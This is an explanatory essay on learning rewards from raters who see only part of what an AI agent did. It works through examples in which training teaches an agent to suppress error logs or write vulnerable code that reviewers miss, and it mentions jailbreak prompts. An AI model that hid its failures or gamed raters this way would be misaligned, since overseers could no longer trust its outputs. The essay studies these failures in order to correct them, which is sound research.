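The rater values a successful CUDA installation at 11 whether the agent used the command with default logging or the one that suppresses errors. A success produces the same log either way, so the learner can infer from the rater's comparisons only the average of the two values, weighted by the rater's belief about which command the agent used. If the rater thinks both commands are equally likely, the learner can't rule out values of 10 with default logging and 12 with suppressed errors.

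This small change reverses the decision. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the average for default logging falls from 3.5 to 3, while the average for suppressing errors rises from 3 to 3.5. A learner with this quality function and a perfect model of the rater's beliefs would still train the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues point out that the reward for a success with suppressed errors can be arbitrarily high, as long as the reward for the other kind of success falls to compensate.

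The model's equations also leave a second trade-off undecided, between the values of stopping and hiding a failure. A log with nothing about CUDA has an expected quality of −2 when the rater thinks both explanations equally likely. The true values are 1 for stopping and −5 for hiding the failure, but −1 and −3 give the same average. State rewards can produce this change without affecting any other log if the rater is equally suspicious of such a log with and without the driver message, which Lang and colleagues assume to keep the algebra simple. If the rater's suspicion differed between the two cases, the learner would have two different equations for the same unknowns, and the trade-off would disappear.

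### Why the NumPy log does not

The NumPy log also has two explanations when it shows nothing after Python, since the agent may have stopped or installed NumPy quietly. Here the learner can find out what stopping is worth from other runs:

G(Python, then stop) = G(stop at once) + G(Python, then failed NumPy) − G(failed NumPy without Python).

The difference between the two failed runs gives the value of having Python. Adding this to the value of stopping at once gives the value of stopping after Python. Each of the three runs on the right has its own log, so comparisons reveal their qualities.

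If the rater believes that a silent log means success with probability 0.9, they value the log 4.5 points above stopping after Python. The learner divides 4.5 by 0.9 and finds that NumPy is worth 5. If the probability is 0.1, the difference is only 0.5 points, and dividing by 0.1 gives 5 again. Because the learner knows this probability, it can correct for the rater's optimism or pessimism.

The same method fails for CUDA because stopping at once also looks the same as trying the installation without the drivers and hiding the failure, so the learner has no clear starting point. Each kind of successful CUDA installation also occurs in only one trajectory, so the learner can't work out its value from another run.

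In the NumPy task, the calculation depends on users minding a failed attempt equally with and without Python. If they minded one kind of failure more, adding up state rewards would give the wrong value for Python and therefore for NumPy. Knowing users' beliefs does not justify this assumption about what they value.

Timing can also provide the missing information. Lang and colleagues describe two hidden states that look the same to the rater but tend to last for different lengths of time. In one version of the example, the first state has probability 0.2 and the second 0.8 after a gap of one step, while both are equally likely after a gap of two steps. The rater's scores for the two gaps give the learner two different equations, which it can solve for each state's reward. If both states tended to last equally long, the equations would carry the same information and the ambiguity would remain.

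### Testing a learner that knows the beliefs

Lang and colleagues tested this idea on the two installation tasks with a synthetic rater. The belief-aware learner assigns a reward to each state, adds up the rewards for each trajectory, and uses B to average over the trajectories that the rater considers possible. It then adjusts the rewards until its predicted choices match the rater's. Ordinary RLHF skips the averaging. In all four comparisons, r was 1.

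| Task and rater's belief | Best policy | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, p_hide = 0.5 | Default logging | Suppress errors | Suppress errors |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, p_hide = 0.9 | Stop | Default logging | Stop |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_default = 0.9 | Default logging | Stop | Default logging |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_default = 0.1 | Default logging | Verbose logging | Default logging |

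The belief-aware learner found the best policy in three cases, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. Both NumPy successes follow from the theorem, because the feedback in those cases determines the quality function. Lang and colleagues attribute the failure in the first row to the remaining ambiguity.

The second row has the same ambiguity, and they consider the learner's success there to be luck. A quality function that assigns −3.5 to stopping and −4.5 to a hidden failure also fits all the feedback in that case, but it would have led the agent to attempt the installation with default logging. The success was luck in the sense that the feedback gave the training procedure no reason to prefer a suitable function, even though all ten training runs settled on one and produced the same policy.

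The better policies do not look better to the rater. In the third row, the agent that stops after Python has a J_obs of 4.5 and a true average of 0, while the agent that installs NumPy with default logging has a J_obs of 1.75 and a true average of 2. A developer who checked the new method by showing the same rater more logs would conclude that the method had made the agent worse.

### When a consistent answer is worse than ordinary training

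Ordinary RLHF must give the same score to all trajectories that share a view, whereas a belief-aware learner may score them differently. Lang and colleagues show that this freedom can do harm. In their example, actions *a* and *b* look the same and are equally good, while action *c* looks different and is better. Suppose *a* and *b* are worth 1 point each, *c* is worth 2, and a rater who sees the shared view thinks *a* and *b* are equally likely.

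Ordinary RLHF finds the correct values and chooses *c*. But the values 4 for *a*, −2 for *b* and 2 for *c* are also feedback-compatible, because *a* and *b* still average 1. A learner that settled on these values would choose *a* and lose a point, even though its model of the rater is correct.

Lang and colleagues suggest looking for learning methods that select safe functions from the compatible ones, or that act cautiously when several remain. Caution works in this example because *c* is worth 2 under every compatible function once the constant is fixed, while *a* and *b* could each be worth much less.

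In the CUDA task, among policies that don't choose at random, the same kind of caution absurdly favours attempting the installation without the drivers and logging the error. This policy always fails, but it is the only one with a guaranteed value, which is −5. Stopping could be arbitrarily bad under some compatible function, as could either way of installing CUDA after the drivers. A cautious learner therefore needs a limit on how extreme the rater's values can be, and the comparisons do not supply one.

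### How accurate the beliefs have to be

Nobody would know B exactly, so Lang and colleagues also consider a learner whose version of B is slightly wrong. Their Theorem 5.4 assumes that the true B leaves no ambiguity. If the error in B is small enough, and the learner picks the quality function that best reproduces the rater's expectations, the error in that function is at most proportional to the error in B. The same kind of bound applies to the error in every policy's average quality, which also limits how much the user can lose if the learner picks the wrong policy.

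The factor of proportionality depends on how clearly the rater's expectations distinguish different quality functions, and it can be large. In the NumPy task, suppose the rater's true p_default is 0.1 but the learner uses 0.15. The rater values a silent log 0.5 points above stopping, so the learner concludes that a quiet success is worth 0.5/0.15, or about 3.3 points, instead of 5. A verbose success is worth 4, and the learner therefore wrongly selects verbose logging. If the true p_default is 0.9 and the learner uses 0.95, the same error of 0.05 gives a value of about 4.7, and the learner still chooses correctly.

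The theorem offers no such protection for the CUDA task, where an ambiguity remains even when B is exactly right.

### Can anyone write down B?

The main objection to this approach is that nobody can specify the belief matrix of a real rater. It would need a row for every possible view and a column for every possible trajectory, and the entries would differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this. Assuming that raters reason perfectly would not solve the problem, because the learner would still need to know which policies each rater considered likely before seeing the log.

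The learner also can't simply infer the beliefs from the same comparisons. In the CUDA task, a rater with p_hide = 0.5 who subtracts 1 point for hiding an error expects a silent log to be worth −2. So does a rater with p_hide = 0.2 who subtracts 10 points. The two also have the same expectations for every other log, so the learner can't use comparisons to tell the suspicious rater from the one who strongly objects to hidden errors. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, in general, a learner can't infer both people's values and how they make choices without further assumptions.

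They reply that an approximate model might be enough, and that researchers might learn one from data instead of writing it down. Theorem 5.4 supports the first claim only when there is no ambiguity and the approximation is already close. Their experiments don't test either claim, since the learner received the exact beliefs of a synthetic rater. They also suggest modelling what people believe about a few features that matter to them, which the next section takes up. But in the blog post, Lang writes that specifying even these simpler beliefs is probably unrealistic because it would require immense progress in neuroscience and psychology.

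Lang hopes to avoid the problem by using a large pretrained model that represents both complete runs and views internally. If the true quality of a run and the rater's expected quality for a view were both simple functions of the model's internal activity, a learner might get from one to the other without an explicit model of the rater. Lang notes that the pretrained model would then arguably be modelling the rater in part, though not necessarily in a way that could be explained to anyone. This was a plan for future work when he wrote the post.

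Lang and colleagues also mention ways to rely less on the rater's beliefs. Raters could question the AI system about what happened, or developers could combine many cheap ratings of partial views with a few expensive ratings of complete runs. In the CUDA task, ratings of complete runs could settle questions that comparisons of logs leave open. A rater who saw both the commands and the log could compare a success with default logging to one with suppressed errors and reveal that the two are worth the same.

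## A code reviewer who misses a vulnerability

A person reviewing a program is more likely to consider whether it works, whether it is easy to follow and whether an attacker could exploit it than to imagine every sequence of steps that could have produced it. Lang and Forré therefore replace beliefs about whole trajectories with beliefs about features like these, which makes the rater much easier to describe. An agent that makes 20 decisions with ten options each has 10²⁰ possible trajectories, and the belief matrix B needs a column for each. A reviewer who cares about three features needs only three numbers for each program.

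### Features, beliefs and values

The **ontology** is a list of features together with their true strengths in every trajectory. The strengths of trajectory t form a list of numbers, λ(t). The **feature beliefs** ε(t) are the strengths that the rater attributes to the trajectory after seeing its view. They can be fractions, so a reviewer who thinks that a program is as likely as not to contain a flaw has a belief of 0.5 about it. The **reward object** R states how much the rater values one unit of each feature. The true quality and the perceived quality are then

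G(t) = Σ_k R_k λ_k(t) and G_obs(t) = Σ_k R_k ε_k(t),

where k runs over the features. Both sums use the same R, because a rater who misjudges a program is wrong about what it contains and not about what they value.

The learner is given the ontology, the feature beliefs and the ratings, and must infer R. It can then apply R to the true strengths to get the true quality.

The belief matrix B is a special case of this model in which each trajectory has a single feature that no other trajectory has. The feature beliefs are then the probabilities in the matching row of B.

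### Four children's stories

In an example by Lang and Forré, a rater scores four children's stories −3, 1, 0 and 4. The learner knows what the rater believes about four features of each story, and infers that the features are worth −2, 2, 1 and −1. The table uses simple, illustrative feature beliefs that lead to the same numbers.

| Story | Cruelty | Humour | Moral | Difficult words | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
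| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Write c, h, m and d for the values of the four features. The ratings give four equations:

c + d = −3
h + d = 1
c + h = 0
h + 2m = 4

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives c − h = −4. Since c + h = 0, cruelty is worth −2 and humour 2. The second equation then gives −1 for difficult words, and the fourth gives 1 for a moral.

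The learner has used only what the rater believed about the stories. Suppose the rater skimmed the end of story 4 and missed a cruel scene with a strength of 1. The rating of 4 still belongs in the equations, because it reflects the story the rater thought they had read. But the learner can now calculate the story's true quality, which is 4 − 2 = 2.

Four ratings are enough here because the four equations are independent. If the rater had believed that humour and a moral were equally strong in every story, the learner could have found only the sum of their values. Comparisons would provide less information than ratings, because the differences between four stories give only three independent equations, so the learner would need a fifth story.

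### The missed vulnerability

Lang and Forré then turn to a reviewer who judges code but never notices that some of it contains a vulnerability. Suppose that the reviewer values a valid program at 3 points, simplicity at 1 point and a vulnerability at −6. The agent has written three programs:

| Program | True strengths (valid, simple, vulnerable) | Reviewer's beliefs | Rating | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
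| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 4 | −2 |

The learner can work out from program A that validity is worth 3, and then from program B that simplicity is worth 1. Program C adds no information, because the reviewer believes the same things about it as about B. The value of a vulnerability, v, is multiplied by zero in every equation.

The learner can therefore infer that C is worth 4 + v but can't determine v. Values of −6, 0 and 2 all fit the ratings. With v = 2, program C would be worth 6 points, the most of the three, and an agent trained on this result would add vulnerabilities on purpose. As with the invoice reminders, more ratings of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

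Now the agent writes a fourth program, D, which is valid and complicated and has a vulnerability that the reviewer notices. Its true strengths are (1, 0, 1), the reviewer's beliefs match them, and the rating is 3 − 6 = −3. Comparing this rating with program A's shows that a vulnerability the reviewer notices lowers the rating by 6 points. The learner can now conclude that C is worth −2, although the reviewer still sees nothing wrong with it and rates it 4.

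The reviewer doesn't need to be certain about the flaw in D. If they thought it had a 50% chance of being real, they would rate the program 0. The learner would divide the −3 difference from program A's rating by 0.5 and again get −6.

This repair assumes that the two flaws are the same feature with the same value. If D has a password written into its code and C has a subtle error in how it handles memory, the reviewer might consider one much worse than the other. The ratings of A, B, C and D would not show this, because the reviewer has reacted to only one of the flaws.

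### Completeness and faithfulness

Lang and Forré call a belief model **complete** if the ratings of all views determine the true quality of all trajectories, leaving no ambiguity. That is, if two reward objects give every view the same rating, they must also give every trajectory the same true quality.

Their Theorem 2.11 gives a condition for completeness that doesn't involve the rater's values. If the rater could hold any values at all, the model is complete exactly when every trajectory's true strengths are a weighted sum of the rater's feature beliefs about some trajectories, meaning they lie in the span of those beliefs.

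With program D included, the strengths of C pass this test:

λ(C) = ε(B) + ε(D) − ε(A)
(1, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1) − (1, 0, 0).

Quality is a weighted sum of features, so the same relation holds for the scores. The true quality of C is the rating of B plus the rating of D minus the rating of A, or 4 − 3 − 3 = −2. This works whatever values the reviewer holds.

Without D, no such sum exists, because every belief has a zero in the last place and λ(C) has a one. Whenever a trajectory lies outside the span, some change to R would alter that trajectory's quality without affecting any rating. Here, the change is to the value of a vulnerability.

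Completeness does not require the learner to know every value in R. If no program ever plays music and the reviewer never believes that one does, the learner cannot infer from the ratings how the reviewer values music, but that value does not affect the quality of any program.

Conversely, a belief model is **faithful** if any two reward objects that give the same true quality to every trajectory also give the same rating to every view. The spanning condition is also reversed, so the rater's beliefs about every trajectory must be a weighted sum of true strengths found in real trajectories.

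The belief model for programs A, B and C alone is faithful but not complete. The reviewer's beliefs about C exactly describe B, which is a real program, so two reviewers who agreed on the true quality of all three programs would also agree on their ratings. But the reviewer overrates C by 6 points. A rater can therefore have a belief model that is faithful in this technical sense and still make badly wrong estimates, because faithfulness only requires that the rater's mistaken beliefs can be put together from things that really occur.

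A model can also be complete without being faithful. Suppose that an agent never writes a backdoor, a hidden way for its author to get into the system, but the reviewer mistakes an unfamiliar encryption routine for one. The reviewer values a valid program at 3 and a backdoor at −5, and rates two valid programs:

| Program | True strengths (valid, backdoor) | Reviewer's beliefs | Rating | True quality |
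|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| With encryption | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | −2 | 3 |

The first program's rating is enough to show that both programs are worth 3, so the model is complete. But it is not faithful, because the ratings also depend on how the reviewer values a backdoor, which never occurs. A reviewer who valued a backdoor at −1 would agree that both programs are truly worth 3 but would rate the second one 2 instead of −2.

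The installation log's belief matrix always gives a faithful model. Each row is a mixture of real trajectories, so values that agree on all trajectories also agree on every mixture of them. Feature beliefs allow more kinds of mistake, because a person can believe in a combination of features that no trajectory or mixture of trajectories has, such as a valid proof of a false conclusion.

### A learner with different features

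In these examples, the learner knew which features the reviewer used, but in practice nobody has a list of the features that matter to a person. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a learner can use a different ontology and still estimate quality correctly.

The learner's belief model **covers** the rater's if, for every reward object R that the rater might have, the learner's model contains a reward object R̂ that assigns the same true quality to every trajectory and the same rating to every view as R does. The learner's features can be completely different from the rater's, and there can be many more of them.

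Their Theorem 3.2 states that the learner can infer the true quality from the ratings if its model covers the rater's and is also complete. In the proof, the learner finds a reward object R₁ in its model that reproduces all the ratings. Because the model covers the rater's, it also contains an R₂ that reproduces both the ratings and the true quality. R₁ and R₂ agree on every rating, so by completeness they also agree on the true quality of every trajectory. R₁ therefore gives the true quality, even though the learner has never identified the rater's own features.

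A learner can achieve covering with what Lang and Forré call an ontology translation, which expresses each of the rater's features as a weighted sum of the learner's. Suppose that the learner has no feature for simplicity or vulnerability, but instead records whether a program is short, whether its variable names are clear, whether it has a password in its code and whether it has an injection flaw, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. The translation might be

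simple = ½ short + ½ clear names
vulnerable = password in code + injection flaw.

The value of a vulnerability, −6, then becomes −6 for each of the two flaws, and the value of simplicity splits in half. Theorem 3.5, on translations, requires the same weights to work for both the true strengths and the rater's beliefs. The learner's features must therefore accurately describe both the programs and what the reviewer thinks about them.

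A more detailed ontology makes covering easier but completeness harder. If the flaw in program C is an injection flaw and the flaw in D is a password, the new model covers the reviewer's model. But the reviewer's beliefs never include an injection flaw, so the learner can give that flaw any value, and C may again look like the best program. With the reviewer's own ontology, the four ratings ruled this out. The learner now needs either a program whose injection flaw the reviewer notices, or a reason to assume the two kinds of flaw are equally bad.

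The learner also can't make up for missing information by using a new ontology. Suppose the reviewer never perceives vulnerabilities. Two reward objects that differ only in the values they assign to vulnerabilities then produce the same ratings but different true qualities. Any model that covers the reviewer's must contain a counterpart to each, and these counterparts also produce the same ratings but different qualities, so the learner's model can't be complete. The same argument shows that a faithful model can't cover a rater's unfaithful model.

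### Reading the features from a foundation model

Nobody could write down an ontology detailed enough to cover the one a real person uses. Lang and Forré suggest taking one from the internal activity of a foundation model, the kind of large pretrained model Lang had proposed using in his blog post.

The foundation model first processes the complete trajectory, and its internal activity provides the true feature strengths λ̂(t). A second step must produce the human rater's beliefs ε̂(t) in terms of the same features. One option is a belief prompt, which directs the model towards what the rater would believe about the trajectory. Another is an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training finished, which may understand less and so make mistakes more like a person's.

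The learner then trains a linear reward probe, which multiplies each internal feature by a weight and adds up the results. It chooses the weights so that the probe reproduces the human ratings when applied to the beliefs. It then applies the same weights to the true strengths and uses the resulting scores to train the policy. For program C, the probe would be trained on a representation without the vulnerability and then score one that includes it.

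Both ways of obtaining the beliefs could fail. An early checkpoint might not use the same internal features as the finished model, so weights learned from one would not apply to the other. The gaps in its knowledge might also differ from the reviewer's. For example, a partly trained network could detect a common vulnerability that a tired person overlooks, but fail to identify what the program is for.

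A belief prompt works only if it changes the features that the probe reads. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested something close to this with personas based on historical people, whose beliefs are fairly well known. Prompting, giving examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on a persona reliably produced answers in character, but did not substantially change the models' internal representations of what is true. Character training, a more thorough method, began to shift these representations, most clearly in larger models.

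If the prompt leaves the relevant features unchanged, the learner assumes that the reviewer saw everything. With the four programs, it would believe that the reviewer noticed the vulnerability in C and did not mind it, but objected strongly to the one in D. No reward object fits both ratings. The one with the smallest squared error values validity at 1.5, simplicity at 4 and a vulnerability at −3:

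| Program | True quality | Score if the learner assumes that the reviewer saw every flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A: complicated, secure | 3 | 1.5 |
| B: simple, secure | 4 | 5.5 |
| C: simple, vulnerable | −2 | 2.5 |
| D: complicated, vulnerable | −3 | −1.5 |

The learner now underestimates the harm of a vulnerability by half and ranks the vulnerable program C above the secure program A. It also overestimates the value of simplicity, because the program whose flaw the reviewer missed was the simple one.

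*Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) examined blind spots more directly. It gave models that process images and text a description of a person's eyesight, then compared their answers with those of people with the condition. The description helped when the models already had general knowledge of the right answer, such as which way an optical illusion misleads people, but made no difference when the answer depended on what the person's vision lacks. In open models, whose internal activity researchers can inspect, the description changed neither the models' information about the image nor their decision.

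Neither study tested Lang and Forré's method. A model might represent another person's beliefs separately from its own view of the facts, and a probe could then read the features for those beliefs if they correspond to the ones the model uses for the facts. *Telling Is Not Seeing* also points out that a simulator doesn't have to perceive less to reproduce a group's errors. A rule applied to the model's own estimates could reproduce them, although the personas in the study didn't achieve this either. A learner could likewise estimate from data how often people notice each kind of flaw, instead of prompting the model to overlook it.

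### How realistic the assumptions are

Lang and Forré develop the method in theory and call for empirical tests. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have had a learner use a model of people's feature beliefs to correct those people's ratings. The method's assumptions, including that quality is a weighted sum of features, are therefore still open to question.

A feature's effect on quality often depends on the other features. Suppose a vulnerability lowers quality by 6 points in a complicated program but by 12 in a simple one, because other programmers are more likely to copy simple code. The true quality of program C is then −8. All four ratings stay the same, because the reviewer still misses the flaw in C, so the learner still estimates C's quality at −2. The learner could add a feature for programs that are both simple and vulnerable, but it would then need a rating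 of a simple program whose flaw the reviewer noticed.

Such combined features also require more detailed beliefs. A reviewer might give a program a 50% chance of working and a 50% chance of being vulnerable. The chance that it is both is 50% if the reviewer thinks the two always go together, and zero if they think each rules out the other. The learner cannot work out which is the case from the two separate beliefs.

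The theorems also assume exact ratings. In the example with four programs, small errors have little effect, because the learner calculates the quality of C by adding and subtracting three ratings. If each were off by 0.1, the result would be off by at most 0.3. But if the reviewer had only a faint suspicion about program D, with a belief of 0.05 instead of 1, the learner would have to multiply the difference between D and A by 20, and the same rating errors could change its estimate for C by 4.1 points. Collecting many ratings would average out random errors, but it would not correct a mistake about the reviewer's belief. If the learner took the belief to be 0.1 instead of 0.05, it would estimate that a vulnerability lowers quality by 3 points instead of 6.

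Other methods try to account for unreliable ratings with less information about the rater. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposed modelling what annotators know and how well they judge by adjusting the formula that converts score differences into choice probabilities. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses disagreement between annotators. It assumes that each comparison has an unobserved true preference, and gives each annotator a table showing how likely they are to choose each label for each possible true preference. The method alternates between estimating the true preferences and updating the tables.

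This can identify an annotator who often disagrees with more reliable colleagues, but it helps little with a blind spot that everyone shares. If all reviewers miss the vulnerability in program C, they agree that it is as good as B, leaving no disagreement to learn from. The table also applies to all of an annotator's comparisons, so it can't represent someone who judges simplicity well but overlooks vulnerabilities. Feature beliefs can, but someone has to identify them first.

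There is some evidence that modelling raters' beliefs is worthwhile. The usual assumption is that raters judge an action as if the agent will behave perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues instead use a formula based on the behaviour the rater expects. In their synthetic experiments, training usually worked best when the rater's beliefs were closest to the theoretical ideal. However, these beliefs concern an agent's abilities, and Dandekar and colleagues do not propose estimating the ideal beliefs in practice.

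A direct test of feature beliefs could use programs with known vulnerabilities. Reviewers would rate the programs, the learner would estimate the programs' true quality, and the reviewers would rate them again after learning about the flaws. If the method works, the learner's estimates should be closer to the second set of ratings than to the first. *Telling Is Not Seeing* recommends checking simulated viewers against individual people and items as well as averages, which would be useful here too because a model could correctly predict that reviewers miss 30% of vulnerabilities and still be wrong about which ones.

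It is hard to measure what the reviewers believed when they gave the first ratings. Asking them whether a program is vulnerable would prompt them to look for vulnerabilities, and the priming experiment by Dandekar and colleagues suggests that even simple interventions can change what raters believe. Researchers could instead ask a separate group and use its average answers. Because the model is linear, averages are sufficient if all reviewers have the same values, or if those who notice more flaws do not also care more about them. However, security specialists probably both notice more flaws and care more about them.

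## Reward models that see less than the whole output

In the code review example, the learner knew what the reviewer believed about each program, but an ordinary reward model learns only from its input and the rater's response.

A reward model's input can differ from what the rater saw, and both can differ from the facts that determine quality. Suppose a high school student asks a chatbot how to pay for college, and its answer describes the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The answer's value depends on the family's income and on whether the amounts it gives are correct. The student rating the answer knows the income but hasn't checked the amounts. The reward model receives only the question and the answer, and neither mentions the income.

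*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a simpler version of this example. The paper uses the term **hidden context** for anything that affects a rater's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. The student's income, the rater's identity and the instructions the rater followed are all hidden context. A wrong amount that the student overlooks is not hidden context, because it affects the quality of the answer but not the feedback.

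### Numerical ratings give an average opinion

Suppose raters give each output a number Y, and the reward model gives the score r(x) to every output with input x. For a single input, the average squared error is

E[(r(x) − Y)² | x] = (r(x) − E[Y | x])² + Var(Y | x).

The score does not affect the second term, and the first is zero when r(x) = E[Y | x]. With enough ratings and a flexible enough model, training on squared error therefore yields the average rating of the outputs that share that input. If 20% of the students have low incomes and rate the answer 9, while the others rate it 4, the reward model gives it the group's average of 5, although no student gave that rating.

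The average rating estimates the raters' opinion, not true quality, so it includes any mistake they share, such as failing to notice the wrong amount. As in the earlier examples, collecting more ratings of the same kind does not correct that mistake.

Giving the reward model more to read does not solve this. The reviewer in the previous section missed the vulnerability in program C and rated it 4, the same as the secure program B. A reward model that reads the complete code can tell the two programs apart, but it learns from the ratings to score both 4. With only a few ratings of C, it might generalise from program D, whose vulnerability the reviewer noticed, and correctly give C a lower score. With more ratings of C, it would learn to give C a 4 instead.

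### Comparisons count wins

Many reward models learn from comparisons instead, which can produce a different ranking. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1 point in 60% of the hidden circumstances and worse by 10 points in the other 40%. Its mean advantage is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. But if raters always choose the better answer for their own circumstances, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The formula that Christiano and colleagues use scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training on numerical ratings would have scored A 3.4 points lower than B.

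The example depends on raters never choosing the worse answer. If they instead follow the choice rule from the installation log with β = 1, they often choose the worse answer when the gap is 1 point but almost never when it is 10. A wins only 0.6 × σ(1) + 0.4 × σ(−10), or about 44% of the time. The size of the gap affects the result because raters make fewer mistakes when the gap is larger. Once β exceeds about 1.6, raters are consistent enough that A again wins more than half the comparisons.

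Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, with more than two answers, a reward model trained on comparisons ranks them by **Borda count** (Theorem 3.1), provided that all pairs are equally likely to come up, data are unlimited and the model can give any answer any score. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning against an answer drawn at random from the whole set, where a comparison with itself counts as half a win. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way.

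The proof uses a condition that holds when training has finished. Leaving out the small penalty that keeps scores from growing too large, the predicted wins of each answer a must add up to its actual wins:

Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c P(a beats c).

The right side is the Borda count times the number of answers. The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count also has a higher score.

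A third answer, C, can therefore change the order of A and B:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 60% of circumstances | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Value in 40% of circumstances | −10 | 0 | −1 |
| Mean value | −3.4 | 0 | −1 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

Answer A still beats each of the others 60% of the time, but B now has the highest Borda count because it always beats C. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, the Borda rule can reject an option that wins every head-to-head contest. Here, B happens to be the right choice. But if A were worth −1.2 in the bad circumstances instead of −10, A would have the best mean, 0.12, and training would still choose B because every comparison would have the same result.

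Processing the comparisons differently would not help, because they are the same in both cases while the best answer differs. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when raters always choose the better option for their circumstances, no algorithm can reliably recover even the order of the options' mean values from comparisons alone. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar result for choosing between whole language models. A list of wins does not show that one prompt was a critical medical question, where a false answer would matter far more than elsewhere. The paper therefore argues for collecting ratings of how much better one answer is than another.

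The Borda count is also an average of relative positions. In each hidden circumstance, an answer gets credit for the share of other answers it beats, so a disastrous answer scores no worse than any other answer ranked last. This is why a majority of students with a slight preference for reading about something else can outvote those who need the grant to afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving less weight to extreme values can be an advantage, since a system that caters to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Another known weakness of the voting rule is that raters can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

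The two methods often agree. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently of the others, and small differences are possible, comparisons rank the answers by their mean values. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that training on comparisons often captures the strength of preferences too, partly because neural networks share information between similar pairs. That argument assumes a single consistent set of values behind the choices, which hidden context can remove. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the possible damage as the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility. It finds much lower limits on this ratio when raters choose with some randomness than when they always choose the better option, which is consistent with the 44% above.

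### Learning a range of scores

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and predicts that a beats b with probability

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context and does not disappear with more data. A developer can inspect the answers with the widest spread, or penalise them in training by using a low percentile of the distribution as the score.

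They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons are based on helpfulness and honesty and the other half on harmlessness, with no labels showing the reward model which basis applied. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safety training.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
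|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, combined data, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, combined data, lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model's figures come from a second version, which learns a probability for each of several fixed score levels. Learning a distribution did not help by itself, and the mean score did worse than the ordinary model. The improvement came from using the low percentile, which is a more cautious score. The distributions did reveal the conflict. In the version with a mean and a standard deviation, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for data on helpfulness alone and 77% for data on harmlessness alone, but 53% when the two were mixed.

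The method cannot recover information that the comparisons lack. With only A and B from the original example, many combinations of means and spreads fit a 60% win rate, and all of them give A the higher mean. A cautious score would favour B only if comparisons with other answers showed that A's value varies more.

Asking the same person again can provide new information. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study users who choose with some randomness, according to a known rule. If a user prefers A with probability p, the rule implies a difference in value of

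(1/β) ln(p / (1 − p)) = (1/β) Σ_k (p^k − (1 − p)^k) / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

One choice per user gives only the average of p across users. Two choices per user also give the average of p², which is how often A wins both, and each further repeat adds another term of the sum. The terms that remain unknown shrink exponentially, so the number of repeats needed to rank a set of models grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in mean value between any two of them. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do fundamentally better.

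Even a few repeats may be hard to get. A January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each. The method also treats each repeat as a fresh choice, although people may remember what they chose before. And it works only if raters are sometimes inconsistent. A rater who always picks the better answer makes the same choice whether the difference is 1 point or 10, so repeats would not correct the original 60/40 example, but numerical ratings would.

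### Scoring an unfinished answer

A reward model can also score an output before it is finished. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a reward model produces a score after each one. Ordinary training uses only the score after the last token. The earlier scores are mostly noise. If they were useful, they would show where an answer went wrong.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, proposes that the score after k tokens should be the average final score of all the ways the answer might continue:

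r(x, first k tokens) = E[r(x, complete answer) | x, first k tokens].

To train for this, he adds two squared errors to the usual loss for comparisons. The first is between each intermediate score and the final score, and the second is between each score and the next. Both work because, as with the numerical ratings above, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the conditional average. In both terms, training adjusts only the earlier score. Otherwise it could also reduce the error by moving the final score towards a poor early guess.

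Nikulkov calls the result temporally coherent reward modelling and compares it with ordinary reward models trained on the same preference data. Halfway accuracy is how often a model identifies the preferred answer from the first half of both answers. The error is the mean squared difference between intermediate and final scores.

| Base model | Halfway accuracy, ordinary | Halfway accuracy, coherent | Error, ordinary | Error, coherent |
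|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 6.22 | 3.19 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 10.68 | 2.22 |
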